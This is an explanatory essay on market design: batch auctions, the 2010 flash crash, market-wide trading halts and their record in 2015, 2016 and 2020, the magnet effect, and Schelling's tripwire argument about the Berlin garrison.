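In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing one-at-a-time order processing with *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders that arrive early in the interval have no priority over later ones. This is close to having the rock-paper-scissors players write down their choices and reveal them together.

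Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $50.00 when its value jumps to $50.10. If she learns of the change before the auction, she can cancel her offer. If she doesn't, several fast traders may want the share, but arriving first no longer wins it. They have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $50.10, so most of the gain goes to the market maker instead of the fastest trader.

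Speed still matters just before each auction. If auctions take place every 100 milliseconds and a trader can react 100 microseconds sooner than the market maker, the trader has an advantage only when news arrives in one 100-microsecond window per interval. If news arrives at random, the chance of that is one in a thousand. Even then, other equally fast traders can bid against that trader.

In *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster connections. The batch auctions had less predatory trading, less spending on speed, lower trading costs and more stable spreads.

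Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that a design without latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading in real markets, as measured by the effective spread, by 17 percent. But exchanges would have to rebuild much of their trading systems to adopt it, whereas a delay is a small addition. Some European exchanges hold periodic auctions of a different design, which have attracted only a limited share of trading. In the United States, a private venue called IntelligentCross has matched some orders every millisecond since 2018.

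Neither delays nor batch auctions increase the number of messages a market maker's own systems can handle. This limit matters especially in options, where many quotes can go stale at once. Aramian and Comerton-Forde note that market makers can typically cancel only one order per message, so some stale quotes may remain when the delay ends. Some exchanges therefore offer mass cancellation, which withdraws many quotes with one message.

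The table compares the fixed delays with batch auctions. IEX's own repricing of resting orders belongs in the unequal column.

| Trader's advantage | Equal delay | Unequal delay | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a stale quote before its owner changes it | Untouched | Reduced, or removed if the delay outlasts the slowest update | Removed, except for news just before an auction |
| Reaching the quote before other fast traders | Untouched | Ranking untouched, but winning is worth less | Removed, except for news just before an auction |
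| Handling more messages in the same time | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Using the same news on another, undelayed exchange | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Knowing something that will stay private for hours | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

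## The flash crash of May 2010 and the trading halts rebuilt after it

A delay can protect a quote from a faster trader, but it can't stop a collapse in prices, because all the selling still goes through a moment later. To stop a collapse, stock markets use trading halts. The best-known case is the *flash crash* of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged for a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In the futures market where the plunge began, prices turned around after a five-second pause.

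### The afternoon of May 6

Investors were already worried about Greece's finances on the day of the crash, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen 161 points, or about 1.5 percent, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC.

The standard account of what came next is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 that afternoon. By 2:30 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the morning.

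At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as protection against a further fall in the shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but the *New York Times* identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to complete one of similar size.

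High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. But they collected only about 3,300 contracts between them, less than 5 percent of what the company wanted to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell by around 3 percent.

The program's 9 percent rule made things worse. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyer wants to keep them. Something like this happened on May 6. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, about 1 percent of the morning's level, and the E-mini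 had lost more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 CME's "stop logic" paused trading in the E-mini. It checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain would carry the price outside a set range, CME stops matching orders for a few seconds but still lets traders enter, change and cancel them. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold more than half of its total while the market was recovering.

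Individual stocks had no such pause, and many reached their worst prices after the E-mini had turned. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much they had lost and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. While they checked, these firms weren't bidding. Some sell orders had only *stub quotes* to trade against, which were prices far from the market that market makers posted to meet a rule requiring them to always quote. Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for a penny. By 3:00 most prices were back to sensible levels, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the stocks' 2:40 levels.

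Each firm that paused trading to assess the situation removed a possible buyer, while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A shared halt would have made the sellers wait too, which is the best argument for having one rather than leaving each firm to set its own.

### Disputes over the cause

High-frequency traders got much of the blame. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. In the 2014 version of the paper, they conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by getting ahead of slower traders, but didn't cause it. When only a few buy orders remain at a price, a fast trader can sell to them first, leaving slower traders, including traditional market makers, with a worse price.

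In a later version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the most active high-frequency trading firms traded in much the same pattern during the fall as on other days. That pattern was apparently harmless enough when there were plenty of buyers. This makes the crash harder to guard against, because an alarm for unusual behavior by these firms might not have gone off.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that on May 6 his program kept up to roughly $200 million of sell orders just above the market price, making selling interest look much heavier than it was. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but that didn't settle whether he caused the crash. He had spoofed on many other days when no crash followed, and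 he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may still have helped scare buyers away earlier in the afternoon.

The mutual fund company's sale can't be the whole explanation either, because prices rose while it was selling the second half. The most plausible account is that a large, badly paced sale hit a market already short of buyers, and that fast trading then sped up the fall. A halt can work before anyone settles the cause. The stop logic needed only current orders and prices, whereas the regulators took almost five months to publish their findings and the authorities took five years to charge Sarao.

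### What the five-second pause can prove

CME Group (2010) credits its pause with letting traders supply badly needed orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally" that followed. The timing fits, since the E-mini hit its low of the day just as the pause began. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that CFTC staff also found that the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal.

But this is one pause on one afternoon, with no similar unpaused market for comparison. The stop logic is also most likely to trigger just after a steep price drop, when bargain hunters are most likely to appear anyway, so they might have arrived at 2:45:33 even without the pause. CME isn't a neutral judge, because it was defending its own system.

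If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders, mostly from other programs, build up before the next trade. That would show that fast machines can benefit from a pause of a few seconds, but it would be little evidence of whether people can. The pause can't have worked by making the big seller reconsider, because five seconds is too short for a person to notice a halt, find out why it happened and change a $4.1 billion order. The company's program carried on regardless, and the pause can't have slowed it much, because the program set its pace by a whole minute's trading.

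The committee that advised the two regulators had a similar concern. Its members thought the pause had worked well but might need to last longer than five seconds after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Market-wide halts before 2010

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, although people often describe them as a response to the flash crash. On October 19, 1987, the Dow had fallen 22.6 percent. The presidential inquiry into that crash, led by Nicholas Brady, concluded that trading had broken down in places as buyers ran out and systems failed, and that planned halts would be better than accidental ones.

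The SEC approved the plan a year later. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall for two hours. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge* reports that some people in the industry thought a halt would frighten investors into selling more, and others thought it would come too late, after the market had fallen a long way.

The original thresholds amounted to falls of 12 and 19 percent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and their industry advisers. But the thresholds were set in points, so they became smaller percentages as the Dow rose. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but they were still too low. On October 27 of that year the Dow started from about 7,715, so a 350-point fall was only 4.5 percent. The Dow had fallen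 that far in percentage terms in a single day 11 times since 1945.

The halts took effect for the first time that afternoon. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for 30 minutes. When it resumed, prices fell quickly and reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30, which closed the market for the day. According to the SEC staff's review of the episode, the Dow fell further at first the next day but finished 4.7 percent higher. The exchanges and regulators decided that the halts had been unnecessary. The halts may even have added to the selling, because investors knew that a second one was close and would lock them in overnight.

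In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the thresholds much higher, at falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow. The 10 percent halt did not apply from 2:30 p.m. onward.

That is why trading continued in 2010. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9 percent below the previous day's close, just short of the 10 percent threshold. The mutual fund company also didn't start selling until 2:32, two minutes after the 10 percent rule had lapsed for the day, so even an 11 percent fall wouldn't have stopped trading. A 20 percent fall at that hour would have closed the market until morning.

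### The new rules

The SEC and the exchanges started with individual stocks. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* describes the May 2010 proposal to pause trading in any stock whose price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. A fall from $40 to $36 in four minutes, for example, would trigger a pause. The exchanges introduced the rule in June, with five-minute pauses. The pause applied on every exchange, an improvement on May 6, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks while its rivals carried on.

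The weakness of this rule is that it can't trigger until a bad trade has happened. The first pause, in June 2010, came after mistaken trades in Washington Post Company shares at about double the going price. The rule stopped trading in a stock that had nothing wrong with it and didn't prevent the mistaken trades.

In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with *limit up-limit down*, which forbids trades outside a moving price band around each stock. The band is centered on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies it normally extends 5 percent above and below that average. It is wider for smaller companies and very low-priced shares, and for many stocks near the close.

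Suppose the average is $40.00, so the band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $38.00, the stock enters a *limit state* for up to 15 seconds. Shares can still trade at $38.00, but not below it. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. If neither happens within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause. The limit state gives fast buyers a chance to prevent the pause, and a single mistaken order for a few shares is unlikely to cause one.

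Because the band moves with the average, it limits the speed of a stock's fall more than the size. If the price drops steadily by 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average is about 2.5 percent above it, so the price stays inside the band. After 20 minutes the stock has lost 18 percent without a pause. The price would have to fall by about 2 percent a minute to reach the bottom of the band.

The market-wide halts deal with slower declines, because they measure the day's total fall. New rules that the SEC approved in 2012 use the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, since it covers many more companies and matches the most heavily traded futures. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are:

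| Fall from yesterday's close | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day, at any time |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. If the index closed at 5,000 the day before and drops to 4,650 at 11:00, trading stops until 11:15. If it then recovers to 4,800 and returns to 4,650 at 2:00, trading continues, and the next halt comes only if the index falls to 4,350.

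These rules would have halted the market on May 6, 2010, when the S&P 500 fell by as much as 8.6 percent. Connault (2020), who was then at IEX, writes that most people came to think a halt that day would have been better. That is probably right, but a 15-minute halt might have begun at about the time the E-mini stopped falling and delayed a recovery that was minutes away. The bands would have been more useful against the strangest trades, because a stock with an average price of $40 couldn't have dropped straight to a penny.

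### What people can do during a halt

The people who stopped their firms' systems on May 6 had to check whether prices were real before they could sensibly trade on them. During a shared halt, they can compare data feeds, read the news and telephone the exchange without missing any trading.

A halt also gives buyers time to appear. Exchanges keep accepting orders during a market-wide halt and then reopen each stock with an auction at a single price, much like one round of the frequent batch auctions that Budish and his co-authors proposed. An investor who takes ten minutes to decide that a share is cheap can trade at the same price as an algorithm that responded at once. But buyers don't always use this time. During the first halt of October 1997, investors with standing orders on the New York Stock Exchange generally left them unchanged or withdrew them.

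A firm whose own software is malfunctioning may most need the time a trading halt provides. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm needed about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight lost more than $460 million. A 15-minute halt would have been too short for its engineers to find the fault, but it would have stopped the losses while they looked.

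Finally, traders can use a halt to raise cash. Anyone who holds futures has to keep a deposit with a broker and add to it after losses. A trader with 100 E-mini contracts worth $55,000 each loses $385,000 when the index falls 7 percent. If she can't find the money in time, her broker may sell the contracts, which pushes the price down further. A halt gives her a chance to borrow or move money from elsewhere, though 15 minutes isn't long to arrange a loan.

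In 1996 the exchanges cut the halts from one and two hours to 30 minutes and one hour, because better technology let them handle large order imbalances more quickly, and the 2012 rules shortened them again. But people don't make decisions any faster than they did in 1988. Connault points out that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the main reason for a halt of that length is to let people think. He leaves it to traders to say whether 15 minutes is long enough. The halts of 2015, 2016 and 2020 provide more evidence on whether it is, and on whether an approaching threshold makes people sell sooner.

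A delay like IEX's applies to every order on every day, so nobody has to detect a problem first. A halt doesn't affect trading on an ordinary day, but when one is triggered it stops everyone, including people who urgently need to sell. A halt can also last long enough for people to act. The five-second pause was about 14,000 times as long as IEX's delay, and a 15-minute halt is more than 2.5 million times as long.

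## How trading halts performed in 2015, 2016 and 2020

The rules adopted after the flash crash had their first serious test on a Monday morning in August 2015. The following January, China introduced a market-wide halt and dropped it within a week. In March 2020, the US market-wide halt triggered four times in eight trading days. The halts worked as planned in all three cases, but whether they helped is much less clear.

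### August 24, 2015

American investors wanted to sell on the morning of August 24, 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 was down more than 5 percent before the 9:30 a.m. market open. E-mini futures had also fallen 5 percent, the most CME then allowed overnight.

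The worst trouble was in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of stocks and whose shares trade on an exchange. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. If a fund share holds $40 of stocks but sells for $38, a firm can buy the fund, sell the stocks and make about $2. The firm must know what the stocks are worth and be able to sell them.

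InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the stocks held by exchange-traded funds didn't open on time on the New York Stock Exchange on the morning of August 24, 2015, because of the exchange's own safeguards against a collapse. Fund prices plunged, and some fell far below the value of the funds' holdings, as the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015). The price bands on individual securities set off 1,278 trading pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The other 220 were in ordinary stocks and other securities.

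The pauses gave people time to think, but they needed prices for stocks that weren't trading. Pausing a fund also stopped the firms that would have bought it cheaply and pushed its price back up. Every exchange observed each pause, but a fund's pause did not depend on whether the stocks it held were trading.

Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that follows Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though all of those stocks opened on schedule. Eighty percent of exchange-traded products had no pause. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for BlackRock, which sells such funds, point out in *US Equity Market Structure* that the market worked for most of the day. The Dow finished 588 points down, according to Schaeffer's *Stock Market Stats for August 24, 2015* (2015).

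The S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent at its worst, so the market-wide halt didn't trigger. But the index doesn't reflect a stock's new price until the stock opens, so the late openings may have made the fall look smaller than it was.

### China's halt of January 2016

China's regulator adopted its halt after a turbulent 2015. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks, fell 5 percent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

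The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, and the second came seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on January 7, and the market closed 30 minutes after it had opened, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2 percent the next day.

The thresholds were very close together. Once the index was down 5 percent, a further fall of only 2.1 percent would close the market. The American thresholds of October 1997 had the same fault, with less than 3 percentage points between them. Under the current American rules, the market has to fall another 6.5 percent after the first halt to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

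On January 7, a Chinese investor who needed cash that day had about 15 minutes to sell. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the European Union's market regulator, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) suggest that the published thresholds may have fed a downward spiral as investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. That is plausible, but the market was already under stress, and two days of data are not enough to tell how far it would have fallen without the rule.

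### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt sell sooner, and their selling triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. A halt gives all traders the same time to think, but the fastest sellers have the best chance of getting out just before it starts.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this can happen even if nobody panics. Their model has one stock, one trading day and two groups of investors. At the end of the day the stock pays an amount that depends on the day's news, with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The optimists, who are right about the stock's prospects, start with 90 percent of the wealth. The pessimists expect the payment to shrink by about 2 percent over the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock.

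Without a halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations:

$$S = \left(\frac{w_A}{S_A} + \frac{w_B}{S_B}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $S_A$ is what the stock would cost if everyone were an optimist, $S_B$ is what it would cost if everyone were a pessimist, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of total wealth. Suppose a quarter of the day has passed, and optimists value the stock at $100 while pessimists value it at $98.50. Prices have been falling, and losses on borrowed money have cut the optimists' share of wealth to 80 percent. The stock then costs about $99.70.

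Suppose the market closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5 percent. After that, an optimist who has borrowed can't sell if the news gets worse, and might lose more than he owns. Investors in the model never risk ruin, so the optimists must have repaid all their loans by the time the market closes. With nobody borrowing, the pessimists can't lend, so they must keep all their wealth in the stock too. They will do that only at $98.50. The pessimists therefore set the price at the threshold, though they own just a fifth of the wealth, and that price is 1.2 percent lower than it would have been without the halt.

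The optimists anticipate this and start repaying their loans as the price nears the threshold, which pushes the price down sooner. Close to the threshold, news that would normally move the price by 1 percent moves it by about 2, so volatility (the typical size of price movements) roughly doubles, to 6 percent a day. Three-quarters of the way through the day, when a closure would be shorter, volatility at the threshold reaches only 4.5 percent.

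Higher volatility makes the halt more likely. If a price moves at random with a daily volatility of 3 percent and is 1 percent above the threshold, it has about a 29 percent chance of reaching the threshold within the next tenth of the day. At 4.5 percent volatility, the chance is 48 percent. A regulator who sets a threshold using data from before the halt existed will therefore underestimate how often the halt will trigger.

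The model leaves out panic, confusion and mistaken orders, so it contains none of the problems a halt could fix. It is presented as a way to measure a halt's costs, and it can't show that they outweigh the benefits. Its halt also closes the market for the rest of the day, which is much closer to China's second threshold than to a 15-minute American halt. *Circuit breakers and market runs* describes a model in which a halt can be useful because it stops people from selling only because they fear they will need cash later. But if many of them need cash now, the halt should be loose enough to let them sell.

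*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the first model, adds a test on real trading. The test used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate and trading volume grew, as the model predicts. But the market is closest to a threshold on days with terrible news, when people would trade more nervously anyway.

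Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, find the wider evidence mixed. One reason is that market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have had to study limits on single stocks or futures. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study of Taiwan in which prices sped up toward the upper limit but only weakly toward the lower one, and a study of India in which trading sped up only near the lower limit.

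### Four halts in March 2020

The American halt triggered four times as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7 percent threshold. The MWCB Working Group, the exchanges and industry advisers who reviewed the halts, gives these times and prices for the S&P 500:

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
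| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Before the first three halts, E-mini futures had fallen overnight to their 5 percent limit. On March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions, so the halt in effect delayed the opening. Investors had had all night to think about the news, and another 15 minutes probably did little to change their views.

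March 18 is a better test of a halt in the middle of trading. The market started falling at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. Prices fell further after the halt, then recovered almost half of the day's loss before the close.

Each time, staff at the New York Stock Exchange saw the halt coming and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before it began. CME had no automatic link to the stock market's halt messages, so its staff waited for the announcement on the call and then stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays, and options exchanges canceled around 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

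CME later widened its overnight limit to 7 percent to match the stock market's first threshold. It also decided that, after a 15-minute halt, futures would reopen five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders would have a current price to guide them. Firms trading funds had lacked this kind of information in August 2015.

People disagree about whether the thresholds acted as magnets. The Working Group argues that they didn't, because prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. That isn't a very good test, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, not where they settle afterward. Stronger evidence for the Working Group's view is that the index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 and 12.18 percent on March 16, each time coming within a percentage point of a threshold without reaching it. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers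 Doing Their Job?*, thought that the falls sped up toward the 7 percent threshold and that the magnet effect was at work. Three of the four halts came after less than six minutes of trading, so there is little evidence either way.

### What the studies compare

The Working Group compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to other volatile days that spring. Price quotes settled soon after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

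A second study, which the World Federation of Exchanges describes in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, compared stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. Selling pressure eased after the halts, and traders had held back from aggressive selling just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. The two groups fared about the same, which suggests that belonging to the index made little difference. But both groups had stopped trading, so comparing them can't measure the effect of a halt.

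*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. It finds that volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading reopened. But trading volume and purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest also rose, so the paper concludes that the halts helped overall.

Guillaumie and colleagues had far more halts to study, because European exchanges stop stocks one at a time. They counted 8,896 halts between April and December 2016. An average day had 44 halts in stocks, but the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union had over a thousand. Their main analysis excludes halts close to the start or end of the day, or to another halt on the same stock, leaving 4,250. They acknowledge that repeated halts are the clearest cases of a market under stress.

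| Study | Halts studied | Comparison | Volatility after the halt | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWCB Working Group | 4 market-wide, US | January 2020 and other volatile days | Soon lower | Auction volumes close to normal |
| World Federation of Exchanges | 4 market-wide, US | Before and after, near the index cutoff | Market conditions better in general | Prices more informative |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | 4 market-wide, US | Difference-in-differences | Higher at first | Wider spreads at first, more buying of hard-hit stocks |
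| Guillaumie and colleagues | 4,250 single-security, Europe | Ten minutes before and after | Lower | Wider spreads |

Nobody can observe what the market would have done on March 9 without a halt. As with the five-second pause in 2010, trading might have calmed down anyway after such a sharp price move, so the before-and-after comparisons may make halts look more effective than they were. The comparisons would be even more misleading if fear of the halt had caused some of the earlier turmoil, because they would count the end of that turmoil as a benefit of the halt.

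The difference-in-differences study doesn't fully avoid this problem either, because every American stock stopped at once and none kept trading to show what would have happened without a halt. The two most favorable studies also come from exchanges or their trade association, which have an interest in defending their own rules. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet model, saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market in March 2020 and told Vereckey that it probably would have been fine without the halts, but that is also a guess, since nobody saw the market trade without them.

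The best comparison comes from the American pauses on individual stocks, which the SEC introduced for some groups of stocks before others. According to a summary by Guillaumie and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak compared stocks that had the pauses with stocks that didn't yet, and found fewer and milder extreme price movements in the stocks with pauses, and no magnet effect. Well-informed traders seemed to hold back some of their trades for fear of triggering a pause. This is good evidence for short pauses in single stocks, but a market-wide halt is different because investors can't sell something else instead.

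### Other venues and longer hours

When a stock's main exchange halts trading, other exchanges may stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues found that in Europe this often makes little difference, because trading on the smaller exchanges almost stopped while investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. They call this a "hidden" halt. A rule may therefore need to coordinate only the venues that traders would use instead, such as the futures market in March 2020.

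Coordination is harder when the market is open all night. About 0.6 percent of American share trading took place overnight in late 2025, according to SIFMA's *Building the Roadmap to 24.7 Trading* (2026). Nearly all of it was on private systems, since no exchange yet traded through the night. Exchanges expect to start on December 6, 2026 (LULD Plan, *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*). Cboe has proposed trading from Sunday evening to Friday evening with an hour's break each night, according to InvestmentNews' *Round-the-clock trading of US equities could begin by year-end*.

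The market-wide circuit breaker tracks the S&P 500 only from 9:30 a.m. If share prices fell 10 percent at 2:00 a.m., it wouldn't stop trading until the regular session began seven and a half hours later. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes the exchanges' proposal for price bands on individual stocks from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Exchanges would reject any order outside a stock's band. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* adds that a stock halted overnight by its main exchange would stay halted for the rest of that session.

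A halt that lasts until morning gives traders the strongest reason to sell before it begins. But the main exchange would decide whether to call this halt, so traders would have no exact trigger price to race toward. The exchanges plan to replace these rules by the end of 2027, once they have data on overnight trading.

### Whether to publish the trigger

Only about half of the European exchanges in Guillaumie and colleagues' study publish their thresholds. Many also end the auction that follows a halt at a random moment, so nobody can time an order for the last instant. Secrecy makes it harder for traders to rush to trade before a halt, but also harder to prepare for one. The conference calls of March 2020 were possible because everyone knew the threshold, and buyers may be more willing to place orders if they know when trading will resume. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence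 on which effect is larger.

Chen doubts that price alone is a good trigger, because a market can fall 7 percent on bad news while working well. He wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder. On May 6, 2010, for example, the disappearance of waiting buy orders would have been a better warning than the size of the fall. But traders can withdraw orders, or post fake ones as Navinder Sarao did, at almost no cost, so a trigger based on waiting orders would be easy to set off on purpose. A price trigger is harder to set off because pushing the shares of 500 large companies down by 7 percent would take an enormous amount of selling.

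## The Western garrison in Berlin as a tripwire

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. The Western powers had no such control over the Soviet army around Berlin during the Cold War, and they couldn't have outraced it either. They kept a garrison in Berlin that was too small to hold the city. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that these troops protected West Berlin anyway, because their defeat would have started a larger war. His argument became the standard case for tripwire forces, but later evidence has cast doubt on several of its steps.

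### A city inside East Germany

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied the western part of Berlin and Soviet troops occupied the eastern part. East Germany surrounded the city, so any Western relief force would have had to cross hostile territory. The Western Allies had about 12,000 troops in Berlin, 7,000 of them American. According to a history published by the CIA, two battle groups of the US Army's 6th Infantry made up most of the American garrison. Around 1960 the two groups were practicing riot control and street fighting.

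Soviet forces could probably have taken West Berlin before help arrived. In terms of the timing condition, the garrison's 12,000 troops could do little to lengthen the attacker's move or shorten the defender's response.

### Schelling's argument

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling begins by distinguishing defending oneself from defending somebody else. Nobody doubted that American troops would fight for California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would fight for France. A public promise wouldn't remove the doubt, because the Soviet Union could expect the United States to reconsider when the moment came and find an excuse to stay out.

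Schelling's remedy is to get rid of the excuse. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat. The enemy then knows he will have to fight if he keeps advancing, and he has the last chance to avoid a clash.

The garrison made a Soviet attack on West Berlin hard for the United States to ignore. Schelling asked what 7,000 troops could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." If the United States did nothing after losing them, it would be humiliated, above all in the eyes of Soviet leaders, who would then have less reason to believe its promises to defend other places.

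West Berlin was also small and had exact borders, so the Soviet Union couldn't take it a few streets at a time and hope that nobody would feel obliged to respond. The Western promise to protect the rest of the city was vaguer, so when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western governments could decide that they had no duty to knock it down. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected that.

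The American response could be slow and still deter a Soviet attack, because the American commitment to West Berlin would have outlasted even a quick Soviet victory there. If the Allies lost the city, they might feel bound to retake it, which could lead to reprisals and counter-reprisals that neither government could be sure of stopping. The United States was threatening to start this process, and it could do so days after the fighting in Berlin had ended.

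Paul Poast and Dan Reiter, writing in War on the Rocks, object that attackers will strike despite a tripwire if they expect to win before reinforcements arrive. Such a *fait accompli* is a bigger danger where the captured land would help the attacker hold off a counterattack, and West Berlin would have given the Soviet army little such help.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

Political scientists distinguish two ways of making a promise believable. A government *ties its hands* by arranging to be worse off later if it breaks the promise. It *sinks costs* by giving up something now that it cannot recover, whether or not it keeps the promise. A man who tells his friends he has quit smoking has tied his hands, because he will be embarrassed if they catch him with a cigarette. If he pays for an expensive course instead, the money is gone whether he quits or not. The payment gives him no new reason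 to quit, but it suggests that he was serious when he made it.

A garrison's wages and barracks are a sunk cost, though a modest one for a force of 7,000. The garrison also ties the government's hands, because staying out of the war would be harder if its soldiers were killed.

Suppose that losing West Berlin would cost the United States 20, in arbitrary units. Sending a relief force would regain the city but cost 10 in itself, and would carry a 4 percent chance of a general war costing 1,000. The expected cost of fighting is

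$$W = 10 + 0.04 \times 1000 = 50$$

Without a garrison, the United States would give up the city, since 20 is less than 50. With a garrison, giving up the city also means abandoning the soldiers who died there. If $L$ is the cost of losing the city and $T$ is the added cost of doing nothing about the deaths, the United States fights when

$$L + T > W$$

| Situation | Cost of staying out | Cost of fighting | Better choice |
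|---|---|---|---|
| No garrison | 20 | 50 | Stay out |
| Garrison, strong reaction to the deaths ($T = 40$) | 60 | 50 | Fight |
| Garrison, weak reaction to the deaths ($T = 10$) | 30 | 50 | Stay out |

The example also shows why Schelling's open-ended process matters. No number of deaths in Berlin could justify choosing a general war, which the example counts as a loss of 1,000. But a president would never face that choice directly. He would decide whether to take a next step that might lead to general war, and the loss from that step is small enough for the deaths to change his decision.

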